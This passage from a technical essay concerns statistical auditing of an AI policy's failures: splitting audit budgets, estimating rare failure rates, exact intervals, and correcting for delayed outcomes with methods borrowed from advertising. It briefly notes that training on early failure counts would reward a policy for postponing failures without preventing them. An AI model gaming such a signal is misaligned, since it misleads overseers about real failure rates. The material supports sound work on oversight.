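The three random designs with fines had the same expected fine, but frequent mild fines worked better than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in audit probability. Variance probably explains part of this difference. Each fine equals one divided by the audit probability, so it acts exactly like an audit weight. With 2% audits, a few heavily fined responses dominated each update, and the most negative training signal was almost four times as large as with 20% audits.

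In the targeted design, Wang and colleagues audited every response that one predictor scored far higher than a second predictor did. They set the threshold for this gap to select 5% of responses from the initial model. As the policy changed, the two predictors disagreed more often, and the share of responses selected rose to 8.2%. An operator who had planned for 1,000 audits would have needed 1,640.

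Per thousand audits, the targeted design raised the win rate by 0.26 points and random audits at 5% raised it by 0.28. This comparison somewhat favours random auditing, because additional audits bring diminishing returns and no random design matched the targeted design's 8.2% audit rate. Quadrupling the random audits from 5% to 20% added only half a point. Targeting may therefore have a small advantage at the same audit rate, but it can't give an unbiased estimate, because responses below the threshold are never audited. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and audit results arrived immediately. With a 90-day delay, fines would arrive long after the update they were meant to influence.

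### Estimating failures and catching them

The best way to divide an audit budget depends on what the audits are for. The next table compares five ways to divide the 1,000 audits in the example. The gap is the difference between the flagged and routine failure rates, which the calibration map must estimate accurately for training.

| Routine audits | Flagged audits | Standard error of total failures | Standard error of the gap, in points | Failures found |
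|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 432 | 3.15 | 20 |
| 741 | 259 | 382 | 1.98 | 36 |
| 450 | 550 | 443 | 1.41 | 65 |
| 241 | 759 | 588 | 1.30 | 86 |
| 100 | 900 | 902 | 1.44 | 100 |

The size of each group doesn't matter for estimating the gap, so the best split of audits is proportional to the groups' standard deviations. The given design is close to that split, so it is a reasonable choice for an operator who mainly wants to calibrate the reward.

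Finding failures is a separate aim. It may let the operator repair the damage, and it lets developers study what went wrong. The expected number of failures found is the sum, over all episodes, of audit probability times failure probability, so it is highest when all audits go to the riskiest episodes. Even then, auditing 1,000 flagged episodes would find only 110 of the month's 2,000 failures and reveal nothing about routine episodes. Unless the predictor is much sharper than this flag, catching more failures is useful mainly for what developers learn from them.

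An operator can divide the budget between estimating the total number of failures and finding individual ones. If 500 audits follow the Neyman split and another 500 go to flagged episodes, together they would find about 73 failures, twice as many as the best split for estimating the total. If staff choose the second 500 by hand, the operator has to leave them out of the estimate, which then has a standard error of 540 failures. If the operator instead draws them at random from the flagged group, all 1,000 audits count and the standard error is 481. It seems best to reserve the random audits of routine episodes first, because only they can find failures where the predictor expects none.

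## When failures are rare

The month's 1,000 audits find about 65 failures, and only four or five of those are routine. The number of failures found determines how precisely the operator knows the failure rate, so more audits help only by finding more failures.

### Counting failures instead of audits

Suppose the operator audits n episodes with equal probabilities, and the true failure rate is q. The number of failures found has mean nq and variance nq(1 − q). Its relative standard error, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is

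√((1 − q)/(nq)) ≈ 1/√(nq)

when q is small. Since nq is the expected number of failures, this is the error of about 1/√k given earlier for a rate based on k failures. A thousand audits at a failure rate of 2% and 100,000 audits at 0.02% both find about 20 failures, so both have an error of about 22%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the same formula for language models. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, an error of 10% takes about 100 billion attempts, which would contain about 100 events.

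The same holds for fitted models. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, considers 20 events in 1,000 cases a problem, 200 in 10,000 possibly acceptable and 2,000 in 100,000 plenty, although the rate is 2% each time. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved that the variance of the fitted coefficients is inversely proportional to the number of events. In large samples, discarding most of the non-events loses no precision, provided that the remaining non-events still far outnumber the events. Duplicating the events adds no information and can increase the variance. In *When Does Oversampling Help?*, Awad and Sengar (2026) tested methods that add synthetic rare cases to data streams with delayed labels. On real data, these methods gave a statistically detectable gain over updating earlier predictions as labels arrived in only one configuration.

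### Failures with unequal weights

With unequal audit probabilities, each failure found adds its audit weight w to the estimated total and about w² to the estimated variance. The relative standard error is then √(Σw²) / Σw, where the sums run over the failures found. This equals 1/√k for

k = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which is the effective number of failures. In *Statistics of weighted Poisson events and its applications*, Bohm and Zech (2013) derive it for particle physics, where analysts weight each detected particle by one over its chance of detection.

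| | Routine | Flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 4.5 | 60.5 | 65 |
| Audit weight | 200 | 18 | – |
| Sum of weights | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Sum of squared weights | 180,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |

The 65 failures therefore give as much information as 2,000² / 200,000 = 20 equally weighted failures, the number an even audit would find. The best split from the previous section finds only 36 failures, but they give as much information as 26 equally weighted ones.

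The usual effective sample size, calculated over all 1,000 audits, is 550 labels. At a 2% failure rate, 550 labels would contain 11 failures. That count is too pessimistic because the formula doesn't account for most failures having small weights. When estimating a failure rate, it is better to apply the formula to the failures alone.

### No failures at all

Suppose routine episodes fail at a rate of 0.1%, so the month has 90 routine failures instead of 900. The chance that 450 audits find none of them is 0.999^450, or 64%. If they find none, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for routine episodes is zero. The corrected estimate is also zero, because the scores predict 450 routine failures and the audited residuals, all −0.5%, subtract 450. Since these residuals are all the same, the calculated standard error is zero too.

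The audits do still limit how high the failure rate could be. If the rate is q, the chance of finding no failures in n audits is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05
n log(1 − q) = log 0.05 ≈ −3
q ≈ 3/n,

because log(1 − q) is close to −q for small q. This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than 30 patients.

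For 450 audits, the bound is 0.67%, or 600 routine failures in the month, while the true number is 90. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 routine audits with no failures.

### Why normal intervals fail

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It assumes that estimates scatter symmetrically around the truth and that the calculated standard error is about right. Neither assumption holds when there are few failures.

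A small count is skewed because it can't fall below zero but can occasionally be much higher than expected. The calculated standard error also tends to be too small when the estimate is too low, as in the earlier example with extreme weights. At a true routine rate of 1%, the normal interval from 450 audits lies entirely below the truth in about 6% of months and entirely above it in less than 1%, when each should happen in 2.5% of months. At a true rate of 0.1%, the interval contains the truth in only 36% of months, because in the other 64% it has zero width.

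Unequal weights increase the skew. For the example month's estimated total, the standard measure of skewness is 0.41, compared with 0.22 for 20 equally weighted failures and zero for a normal distribution. The same pattern appears in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which compares ways to estimate how often models write failing code. Where the sample covered the relevant cases worst, weighted estimates were far below the true count, or far above it when a single rare failure accounted for most of the estimate. Unweighted sampling with the same number of labels usually found no failures.

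### Pro-Active Inference and credit-card fraud

Choosing audits adaptively can make this problem worse. Wu and colleagues' Pro-Active Inference, described earlier, picks each new case from all those still unlabelled. It spreads half of the selection probability evenly over these cases and the other half in proportion to the predictor's uncertainty. Each draw gives an estimate of the total, which is the sum of the known outcomes, the predictions for all other cases, and the new case's residual divided by its selection probability. The final estimate is the average over all draws. It stays unbiased although the predictor learns from every label, because the predictions and selection probabilities for each draw use only earlier outcomes.

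In tests on eight datasets, between 2.5% and 25% of the cases were labelled. On seven of the datasets, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Pro-Active Inference was more precise than sequential active inference at all ten labelling budgets on five of these seven, at nine on the sixth and at three on the seventh. It was more precise than sampling evenly with the same predictions on only four of the seven. On the other three, updating the predictor had made its predictions worse, and keeping the original predictor was enough to make Pro-Active Inference more precise than sampling evenly.

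The eighth dataset contained 142,404 credit-card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With 2.5% of the transactions labelled, uniform sampling would find between five and six frauds on average.

| Method | Selection | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Active Inference | By uncertainty | 64.6% |
| Sequential active inference | By uncertainty | 82.0% |
| Prediction-Powered Active Testing | By uncertainty | 63.4% |
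| Even sampling, with predictions | Even | 92.1% |
| Even sampling, without predictions | Even | 92.1% |

The initial predictor gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. A rule that selects cases by uncertainty can make such frauds unlikely to be labelled. At worst, their chance of selection is half what it would be under uniform sampling, and each one found then counts as about 80 frauds in the estimate. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples containing none of these frauds produce both a low estimate and a small standard error. They left the dataset out of their efficiency comparisons because a narrow interval is no advantage if it misses the true value.

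### Exact intervals

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the exact distribution of the count instead of a normal approximation. Its upper end is the highest failure rate at which the audits would have a 2.5% chance of finding that few failures or fewer, and its lower end is the lowest rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of finding that many or more. If the 450 routine audits find one failure, the normal interval runs from −0.2% to 0.7% and misses the true rate of 1%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.01% to 1.2% and includes it. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but this guarantee often makes it wider than necessary.

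It also requires equal weights, so the operator must calculate one interval per group and combine them. In the harder case, with no failures in 450 routine audits and 60 in 550 flagged ones, the 97.5% upper bounds are about 735 and 1,380 failures. Their sum is a 95% upper bound of about 2,100 for the month, compared with a true number of 1,190.

Bohm and Zech approximate a weighted total by a multiple of an ordinary count. For the example month this is 100 times a count with mean 20, which gives an interval of about 1,220 to 3,090 failures, compared with 1,120 to 2,880 from the normal approximation. Bohm and Zech found their approximation better than the normal one in every case they simulated, though less accurate when a few large weights are mixed with many small ones, as they are here. If the audits find only one routine failure, the effective number of failures rises from 20 to 28. The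 interval then ends at about 1,880 and misses the true 2,000, because the approximation corrects for skew but not for failures that the audits missed.

The bootstrap, which resamples the audited outcomes, doesn't help when there are no failures, because every resample contains no failures either. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that bootstrap intervals can then collapse to zero width, while *empirical Bernstein* intervals do not. Empirical Bernstein intervals add an allowance for the largest possible outcome, so they also work for graded outcomes, but they are wide. For 450 audits without a failure, the standard formula gives an upper bound of 1.9%, nearly three times the exact bound.

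Operators who check the results every week need further protection, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. One option is an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. In that case, it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) combines e-values with a predictor, and the error guarantee holds even if the predictor and the rule for collecting labels keep changing.

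### Strata and shrinkage

Better groups, or *strata*, can raise the effective number of failures. Suppose a sharper flag marked 10,000 episodes containing 90% of the month's failures. With the best split of 1,000 audits, the standard error would fall from 382 to about 256 failures, equivalent to 61 equally weighted failures instead of 27. But the routine audits would then find only about one failure on average, and none in 31% of months, so exact bounds for the routine group would be even more necessary.

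Dividing episodes into many groups makes each group's own rate harder to estimate. If the routine episodes consist of ten kinds with 45 audits each, most kinds will have no audited failures. *Shrinkage* pulls each kind's rate towards the average of related kinds:

(k + m r) / (n + m),

where k is the number of failures in n audits, r is the average rate and m is the number of audits that the average counts for. With r = 1% and m = 300, a kind with no failures gets 0.9% instead of zero, and a kind with two failures gets 1.4% instead of 4.4%. The price is bias for unusual kinds. One that really fails 5% of the time would get only 1.5% on average. The choice of m therefore matters a great deal, and a handful of failures can't determine it.

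A Bayesian analysis that counts earlier knowledge as m extra audits also gives this formula. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend including such knowledge when a sample contains no events. They point out that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to different estimates. For 450 audits without a failure, treating all failure rates as equally likely beforehand gives an average of 199 routine failures in the month, while the Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, gives 100.

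Winkler and colleagues also warn that upper bounds, though meant to be cautious, can lead to bad decisions later. If one kind of episode has 450 audits without a failure and another has 45, the upper bounds on their failure rates are 0.7% and 6.4%. An operator who used these bounds to set rewards would train the policy to avoid the second kind just because it had fewer audits.

### Graded outcomes

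Audits can also record how close an episode came to failing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that calculates the probability of a rare event as a product of larger probabilities, each the chance of reaching the next level of a score given that the previous level was reached. With one fixed set of audits, this gains nothing over counting failures directly. If 20 of 1,000 episodes at least come close to failing and one of those 20 fails, the product is 20/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/1,000, the same as the direct count.

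The operator can estimate the failure rate more precisely if other data can supply one of the factors. Suppose that 20 of 400 near misses in earlier months became failures. This 5% share and the near-miss rate each have a relative error of about 22%, so their product has an error of about 31%. An estimate based on the single failure found directly would have an error of about 100%. The improvement depends on near misses still becoming failures as often as before, which a new policy could change.

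An operator may instead want the average loss. Accountants face this problem when they audit ledgers in which few entries are wrong and a few errors are very large. In *Inference on rare errors using asymptotic expansions and bootstrap calibration*, Helmers calculates an upper limit for the total error by adjusting the limit from a normal approximation for skew and then using resampling to correct its coverage.

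### Incident reports

Operators learn of some failures without an audit, because a customer complains or a service goes down. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), King and Zeng studied how to use data selected by outcome. Their example was a dataset with 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, only 1,042 of them at war. They recommend collecting all the wars and a random sample of peaceful cases, usually no more than two to five times the number of wars.

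Failures are then far too common in the data, but for a logistic model the correction is simple. The model is

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b x,

where x stands for an episode's features. Suppose each failure enters the data with probability s₁ and each success with probability s₀, whatever its features. The odds of failure in the data are then s₁/s₀ times the true odds. Taking logs adds log(s₁/s₀) to the intercept a and leaves b unchanged. The corrected intercept is

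a − log[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (y/(1 − y)) ],

where τ is the failure rate among all episodes and y is the share of failures in the data.

Suppose users report a random 500 of the example month's 2,000 failures, and the operator compares them with 1,500 randomly chosen successes.

| | Routine | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reported failures | 225 | 275 |
| Successes | 1,364 | 136 |
| Failure rate in the data | 14.2% | 66.9% |
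| Corrected, τ = 2% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Corrected, τ = 1% | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Corrected, τ = 3% | 1.5% | 15.8% |

The operator can't get τ from the reports, so it has to come from random audits or another source. If τ is uncertain, Zelig, a statistics package that implements the method, accepts a lower and an upper bound for it. But the reports do allow a precise comparison between kinds of episode. They give the ratio of the flagged to the routine odds with an error of about 13%, compared with 49% for the month's audits alone.

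The second requirement is that the chance of a report not depend on the episode's features. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of the US population. Besides having cancer, the patients differ from the population in having sought care and received the right tests. In the example month, if users reported 40% of flagged failures but only 10% of routine ones, the corrected failure rates would be 15.7% for flagged episodes and 0.4% for routine ones. The routine rate would be less than half its true value even with the correct τ. Reports therefore can't replace random audits of routine episodes, where users are probably also most likely to overlook failures.

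### Planning the number of audits

Estimating a failure rate q with a relative standard error of 25% takes about 16 failures, or 16(1 − q)/q audits if every case is equally likely to be audited. A predictor with the best tuning factor reduces this number by a fraction R², its squared correlation with the outcome. For a yes-or-no predictor, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) calculates R² from the failure rate, the share of failures detected and the share of successes correctly passed. The table uses the earlier alarm, which detects half of all failures and goes off for 1% of successes.

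| Failure rate | Audits without a predictor | With the alarm | With a predictor whose R² is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 144 | 88 | 72 |
| 1% | 1,584 | 1,328 | 792 |
| 0.1% | 15,984 | 15,615 | 7,992 |

The same alarm reduces the number of audits needed by 39% when 10% of episodes fail, by 16% when 1% fail, and by only 2% when 0.1% fail. At that lowest rate, false alarms outnumber detected failures by 20 to one. When failures are rare and the predictor is calibrated, R² is approximately the average score of the episodes that go on to fail. The predictor therefore has to give those episodes an average score of about 50% to halve the number of audits.

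Even 16 failures give only a rough estimate, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.6 to 1.6 times the observed rate. At 1,000 audits a month, reaching this precision for a failure rate of 0.1% would take 16 months, or eight with the better predictor, but the operator in the example releases a new policy every month.

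## Outcomes that have not arrived yet

An operator who releases a new policy every month needs to judge each one before its 90-day outcomes are complete. A failure can surface at any time during the 90 days, but the operator can confirm a success only on the last day, so most audits of a recent policy are still *pending*. The example here assumes that 40% of failures surface within 30 days of the episode, 75% within 60 days and all within 90. To keep the arithmetic simple, it also assumes that all of a month's episodes take place on the same day.

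### Two opposite errors

After 30 days, 800 of the example month's 2,000 failures have surfaced. An operator who counts "no failure so far" as a success gets a failure rate of 0.8% instead of 2%. Audit weights don't correct this error, because only about 26 of the 65 failures that the audits will eventually find have surfaced, and their weights add up to 800. The corrected estimate also averages 800, because the scores cancel.

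Leaving out the pending episodes but keeping the failures already seen makes the estimate too high, because failures become known sooner than successes. Suppose the operator has three months like the one in the example, now 30, 60 and 90 days old, and knows of every failure that has surfaced.

| Age | Failures surfaced | Successes confirmed | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 800 | 0 | 99,200 |
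| 60 days | 1,500 | 0 | 98,500 |
| 90 days | 2,000 | 98,000 | 0 |
| All | 4,300 | 98,000 | 197,700 |

Without the pending episodes, the failure rate is 4,300/102,300, or 4.2%. Counting them as successes gives 1.4%.

Statisticians call a pending outcome *censored*, because the operator knows only that any failure will take longer to appear than the time that has passed since the episode. Many methods for learning from pending outcomes come from online advertising. Some companies are paid only when an ad leads to a conversion, meaning a purchase or another agreed action, so they have to predict the chance of a conversion each time they show an ad. In a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, half of the conversions came more than a day after the click and 13% more than two weeks after (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020, *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates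 under Delayed Feedback*). Both errors also occur in advertising. Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026, *MTL-MHOL*) trained a random forest on Criteo data that included recent conversions but left out recent ads without one. The model overestimated the average conversion rate by 3.8 percentage points, when the true rate was 4.9%.

### Waiting for complete outcomes

The simplest correction is to drop all episodes less than 90 days old, including those that have already failed. In the table, this leaves the last month and gives the correct 2%.

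The resulting estimate is out of date. On 10 June, only episodes from 12 March or earlier have complete outcomes, so none come from versions 2, 3 or 4 of the policy. Even short delays can matter. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, report that at Twitter, updating an advertising model just five minutes late could seriously harm its performance.

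A shorter wait may be a reasonable compromise. Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, simulated a learner with a fixed period for collecting data. Labels read early were often wrong. The learner's excess error was 6.8 percentage points with no wait, fell almost to zero with a moderate wait, and rose again as longer waits shrank the sample.

### Dividing by the share that has surfaced

Let G(a) be the share of failures that surface within a days. This is the *delay curve*. A failing episode adds to the count only if the operator audits it and its failure has surfaced, which happens with probability p G(a). The operator can therefore estimate the number of failures as

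Σ A Y(a) / (p G(a)),

where Y(a) = 1 if the failure has surfaced by the episode's present age. These are *censoring weights*, and the estimate is unbiased for the same reason as Horvitz–Thompson. After 30 days, each routine failure counts as 200/0.4 = 500 failures and each flagged one as about 45. An average draw has 1.8 routine and 24.2 flagged failures by then, which gives 900 + 1,100 = 2,000.

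| Age of the month | Rate without correction | Rate after dividing by G | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.8% | 2% | 0.71 |
| 60 days | 1.5% | 2% | 0.51 |
| 90 days | 2.0% | 2% | 0.45 |

The early estimate is noisier because it is based on fewer failures, with an effective number of 8 after 30 days compared with 20 after 90 days. In the corrected estimate, the operator divides the outcome, but not the score, by G, so the residual becomes Y(a)/G(a) − f.

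The operator has to estimate the delay curve from earlier episodes. The standard method, published by Kaplan and Meier in 1958, uses each episode for as long as the operator has followed it. It works like this for the three months above, in steps of 30 days.

| Days since the episode | Episodes followed, without an earlier failure | Failures | Failure rate in this period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 300,000 | 2,400 | 0.800% |
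| 31–60 | 198,400 | 1,400 | 0.706% |
| 61–90 | 98,500 | 500 | 0.508% |

The chance of getting through all three periods without a failure is

0.99200 × 0.99294 × 0.99492 = 0.98,

so the failure rate is 2%. The same product gives a rate of 0.8% after one period and 1.5% after two. Dividing these by 2% gives G(30) = 40% and G(60) = 75%. With audited episodes, the operator replaces the counts with sums of audit weights.

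This method assumes that the three months have the same failure rates and delays. The last row depends entirely on the oldest month, and therefore on the oldest policy.

The curve is also uncertain when failures are rare. If the operator estimates it from a single earlier month's audits, the 40% has a standard error of about 11 points. This raises the standard error of the 30-day estimate from 0.71 to about 0.9 points, twice what it would be after waiting. With a year of earlier audits, the standard error of the 30-day estimate would be 0.72 points, if the delays stayed the same throughout.

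In a simulation by Gaikwad, censoring weights brought a classifier's excess error down to zero as the data grew. Discarding pending cases or treating them as negative left the excess error at about 2.5 points, even with 6,400 examples.

### A joint model of outcome and delay

*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) predicts each case's outcome and its delay together. In the terms used here, q(x) is the probability that an episode with features x fails, and λ(x) is the daily rate at which its failure would surface. The delays follow an exponential distribution, so a failure stays hidden for at least a days with probability exp(−λa).

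Each episode contributes one of two terms to the log-likelihood, and the fit maximises their sum. If a failure surfaced after d days, the term is

log q(x) + log λ(x) − λ(x) d.

If no failure has surfaced after e days, it is

log[1 − q(x) + q(x) exp(−λ(x) e)].

The second term covers two possibilities: either the episode will never fail, or it will fail but the failure is still hidden. Their relative sizes give the probability that a pending episode will still fail,

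q exp(−λe) / [1 − q + q exp(−λe)].

In the example, 60% of failures are still hidden after 30 days. With 0.6 in place of exp(−λe), a pending flagged episode's chance of failing falls from 11% to 6.9%, and a pending routine episode's falls from 1% to 0.6%.

The model can't separate q from λ if all the episodes are young compared with the typical delay. In that case exp(−λe) is close to 1 − λe, so the second term is approximately log(1 − qλe) and the first is approximately log(qλ). Both depend only on the product qλ, so a policy that fails often but slowly looks the same as one that fails rarely but quickly.

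Assuming an exponential delay curve can also cause errors. An exponential curve that reaches 40% at day 30 reaches only 64% at day 60 and 78% at day 90. If all failures have actually arrived by day 90, an operator who relies on this curve would still expect more and would raise a correct failure rate of 2% to 2.6%. Any other delay curve G can replace the exponential one, with 1 − q G(e) inside the second logarithm.

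Fitting the joint model is slow. *Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) instead fits an ordinary logistic regression that treats every case that has not converted as if it never will, then corrects the coefficients with an estimated delay curve. This correction is essentially a regression version of dividing by G.

### Replaying an earlier deadline

Yasui and colleagues avoid choosing a shape for the delay curve. They call the difference between present labels and final outcomes a *feedback shift*, and correct it by weighting each case in the training data. A surfaced failure gets the weight

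1 / P(surfaced by now | fails, x),

and an episode without a failure so far gets the probability that it will turn out to be a success. In the example after 30 days, a surfaced failure has a weight of 2.5 and a pending flagged episode has a weight of 0.931. Of all flagged episodes, 4.4% have a surfaced failure and 95.6% don't, so the weighted shares are 0.044 × 2.5 = 11% and 0.956 × 0.931 = 89%, as they should be. To fit a calibration map on pending audits, the operator can multiply these weights by the audit weights.

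The weights come from a replay of the past.

1. Choose an earlier date as a hypothetical deadline, and drop all episodes after it.
2. Record each remaining episode's age at the deadline and whether a failure had surfaced by then.
3. Compare this with what the operator knows today. Some episodes that seemed successful at the deadline have since failed.
4. Train one model to predict, for episodes that failed, whether the failure had surfaced by the deadline. Train a second to predict, for episodes that had no failure by then, whether they really were successes.
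5. Apply both models to today's data, using the episodes' present ages.

The deadline should ideally be 90 days ago, so that all the replayed outcomes are complete, but then the replayed episodes are old. A more recent deadline introduces bias. If it is 30 days ago, an episode that was 30 days old at the deadline is now 60 days old, and only 75% of failures have surfaced by that age. We would estimate from the replay that 40/75, or 53%, of failures surface within 30 days, and the estimated failure rate would be 1.5%. Criteo tracked conversions for 30 days, but Yasui and colleagues placed the deadline only seven days back to keep the data recent. Prediction accuracy was stable for deadlines from one to seven days back.

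### Results in advertising

Yasui and colleagues compared prediction errors on the Criteo data by log loss, where lower is better. Log loss was 0.408 when pending cases counted as negative, 0.399 with Chapelle's model and 0.393 with feedback-shift weighting. Training took about 140 hours for Chapelle's model and 2 hours for the weighted model. In a two-week live test on one campaign, the weighted model won 31% more conversions than the uncorrected model and spent 28% more. The uncorrected model had underestimated the value of ads and bid too little.

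Twitter's training system immediately entered every ad as a negative record and added a positive record if the user clicked later. If the true click rate is p, the share of positive records is b = p/(1 + p). Ktena and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict b and converted its predictions with p = b/(1 − b). In a week-long live test, this raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 54%. The conversion works without a delay curve, but only if the stream is fairly steady, so that positive records arriving for older ads make up for those still missing for new ones.

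Recent work has improved only slightly on the accuracy of these methods. Tejera Vicente and colleagues divide the waiting time into four periods and train a separate output of one neural network for each. They train each output on cases that have completed its period or converted during it, leaving out those that converted earlier, so the first output can be trained on much more recent data than the last. They then combine the outputs using the Kaplan–Meier product. On Criteo data, their method reduced log loss by 36.7% compared with always predicting the average, and feedback-shift weighting reduced it by 36.4%. A network without the periods achieved only 28.9%, but adding a single constant to its log-odds raised that to 36.7%, so nearly all of its disadvantage was an error in the average rate. The constant came from a day of complete outcomes that would not have been available in time.

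*Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) deals with outcomes that can change after they arrive, such as a purchase the customer later returns. Chapelle's model assumes a conversion is final. An operator would face the same problem if some reported failures later turned out to be false alarms, and would then need a second delay curve for the time until a report is withdrawn.

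### When the delay curve is wrong

On average, the estimate from censoring weights equals the true failure rate times the true G(a) divided by the assumed G(a). Suppose the true failure rate is 2% and 40% of failures surface within 30 days. If the operator assumes 50%, the estimate averages 1.6%, and if the operator assumes 30%, it averages 2.7%. The same 10-point errors do less harm at day 60, when 75% of failures have surfaced. Assuming 85% gives 1.8%, and assuming 65% gives 2.3%. Good scores don't protect against this error, because they cancel out of the average.

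**Subtle failures.** Failures that the predictor doesn't expect may also take longer to notice. Suppose that within 30 days 620 of the 1,100 flagged failures have surfaced, but only 180 of the 900 routine ones. The overall share is still 40%, so the estimated total is right. But the estimated failure rates are 15.5% for flagged episodes and 0.5% for routine ones, when the true rates are 11% and 1%. If 20,000 episodes were flagged instead of 10,000, the overall estimate would be wrong too, at 3.5% when the true rate is 3%. A separate delay curve for each group fixes this, but routine audits find only four or five failures a month from which to estimate the routine curve.

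**Serious failures.** Separate delay curves are harder to apply when failures can be told apart only after they surface. Suppose 200 of the month's failures are serious and only 20 of them surface within 30 days. Dividing 20 by 40% gives 50 serious failures, a quarter of the true number. The operator should treat serious failure as a separate outcome and estimate its delay curve from completed audits.

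**A new policy with longer delays.** *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) notes that delay curves in advertising differ between advertisers and can change over time. A new policy could also change the curve. Suppose it fails 3% of the time, but only 25% of its failures surface within 30 days. The operator would see 750 failures, divide by the old policy's 40%, and estimate a failure rate of 1.9%. The new policy would seem slightly safer than the old one, although it fails 50% more often. Training on early failure counts would make this worse, since it would reward changes that postpone failures without preventing them.

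Early data alone can't rule this out, so an operator without complete outcomes for the new policy should report a range. If G(30) could be anywhere from 25% to 55%, 800 surfaced failures are consistent with failure rates from 1.5% to 3.2%.

The example counts only failures within 90 days, but failures can keep arriving after that. An operator who wanted to know how many episodes *ever* fail would have to guess how many arrive later. The three 30-day periods bring 800, 700 and 500 failures. If each later period brought half as many as the one before, the eventual failure rate would be 2.5%. If the number fell by only 10% each time, the rate would be 6.5%. Both patterns fit the first 90 days equally well, so it is better to choose a fixed horizon and state it with the result. Gaikwad notes that there is still no theoretical guarantee for learning when delays have a heavy tail.

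### Interim estimates for data streams

Prati and de Faria propose a way to monitor a classifier without waiting for outcomes. Each new case counts immediately, with its calibrated probability g in place of the outcome Y. If the true outcome arrives later, it replaces g. The remaining error is the weighted sum of Y − g over the cases whose outcomes have not arrived. This error averages zero if g is calibrated for those cases and if whether an outcome has arrived doesn't depend on its value among cases with the same g and the same prediction.

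Calibration therefore largely determines the bias. In simulations without delay, Prati and de Faria used eight sets of probabilities with different calibration errors, and the bias rose almost exactly in proportion to the error. On real card transactions, uncalibrated scores gave an estimated F1, a combined measure of accuracy on the rare class, of 0.95 when the true value was 0.01. All of the missing outcomes belonged to transactions that the classifier had flagged, and its own scores made those flags look correct.

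They tested the calibrated version on these transactions and on records of network attacks. Every unflagged case received an outcome, while each flagged case had a 10% chance of receiving one. The simulated delays averaged 300 cases. The table gives the bias in *recall*, the share of true frauds or attacks that the classifier flags.

| Data | Delay | Known outcomes only | Interim estimate | Exact audit weights |
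|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | No | −0.426 | −0.010 | −0.005 |
| Card fraud | Yes | −0.416 | −0.140 | −0.004 |
| Network attacks | No | −0.235 | −0.004 | 0.000 |
| Network attacks | Yes | −0.248 | −0.004 | 0.000 |

The interim estimate recovered recall on the network data, and on the fraud data when there was no delay. It recovered other measures only partly. On the network data, it underestimated precision (the share of flagged cases that are real attacks) by 0.09 and specificity (the share of harmless cases left unflagged) by 0.07. Weighting by the exact audit probabilities was nearly unbiased for recall in all four tests, so an operator who has recorded those probabilities has little reason to replace them with interim ones.

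The method is also inaccurate when delay depends on the outcome, as it does in the example month. Suppose the calibrated scores are 1% for routine episodes and 11% for flagged ones. After 30 days, the operator would add the 800 surfaced failures to 1% of the 89,640 pending routine episodes and 11% of the 9,560 pending flagged ones. The resulting estimate of 2,748 failures, or 2.7%, is too high because episodes that have gone 30 days without a failure are less likely to fail than new ones. Using the 0.6% and 6.9% calculated earlier would give exactly 2,000, but calculating those figures requires a delay curve. Prati and de Faria keep the probability assigned at the start. In one of their simulations, positive outcomes took twelve times as long to arrive as negative ones, and the interim estimate had a recall bias of 0.055, while an estimate from known outcomes alone had almost none.

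Interim estimates are most useful when delays are short compared with the period the estimates cover. If most outcomes arrive after that period, the estimate consists almost entirely of the model's own probabilities. On 10 June, version 4 of the policy has been in service for nine days. An interim estimate of its failure rate would be close to its average calibrated score. The map that produces this score was fitted to data in which the only complete outcomes under the recent policies come from the first days of version 1. To learn more about version 4 that soon, the operator would need early signals that help predict its final outcomes.

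## Early signals in place of final outcomes

The operator may already have an *early signal* of how version 4's episodes are turning out, such as whether the customer complained within a week. By 10 June, this signal is available for every episode from the first three days of the month, audited or not. However, it is difficult to convert complaints into an estimate of failures after 90 days.

### The surrogate index

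Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, proposed a method for studies of job training and education, where the results of interest can take decades to appear. The operator uses old episodes with complete outcomes to estimate the expected outcome for each value of the early signals. This fitted function, h, is the *surrogate index*. The operator then averages h over all the new episodes.

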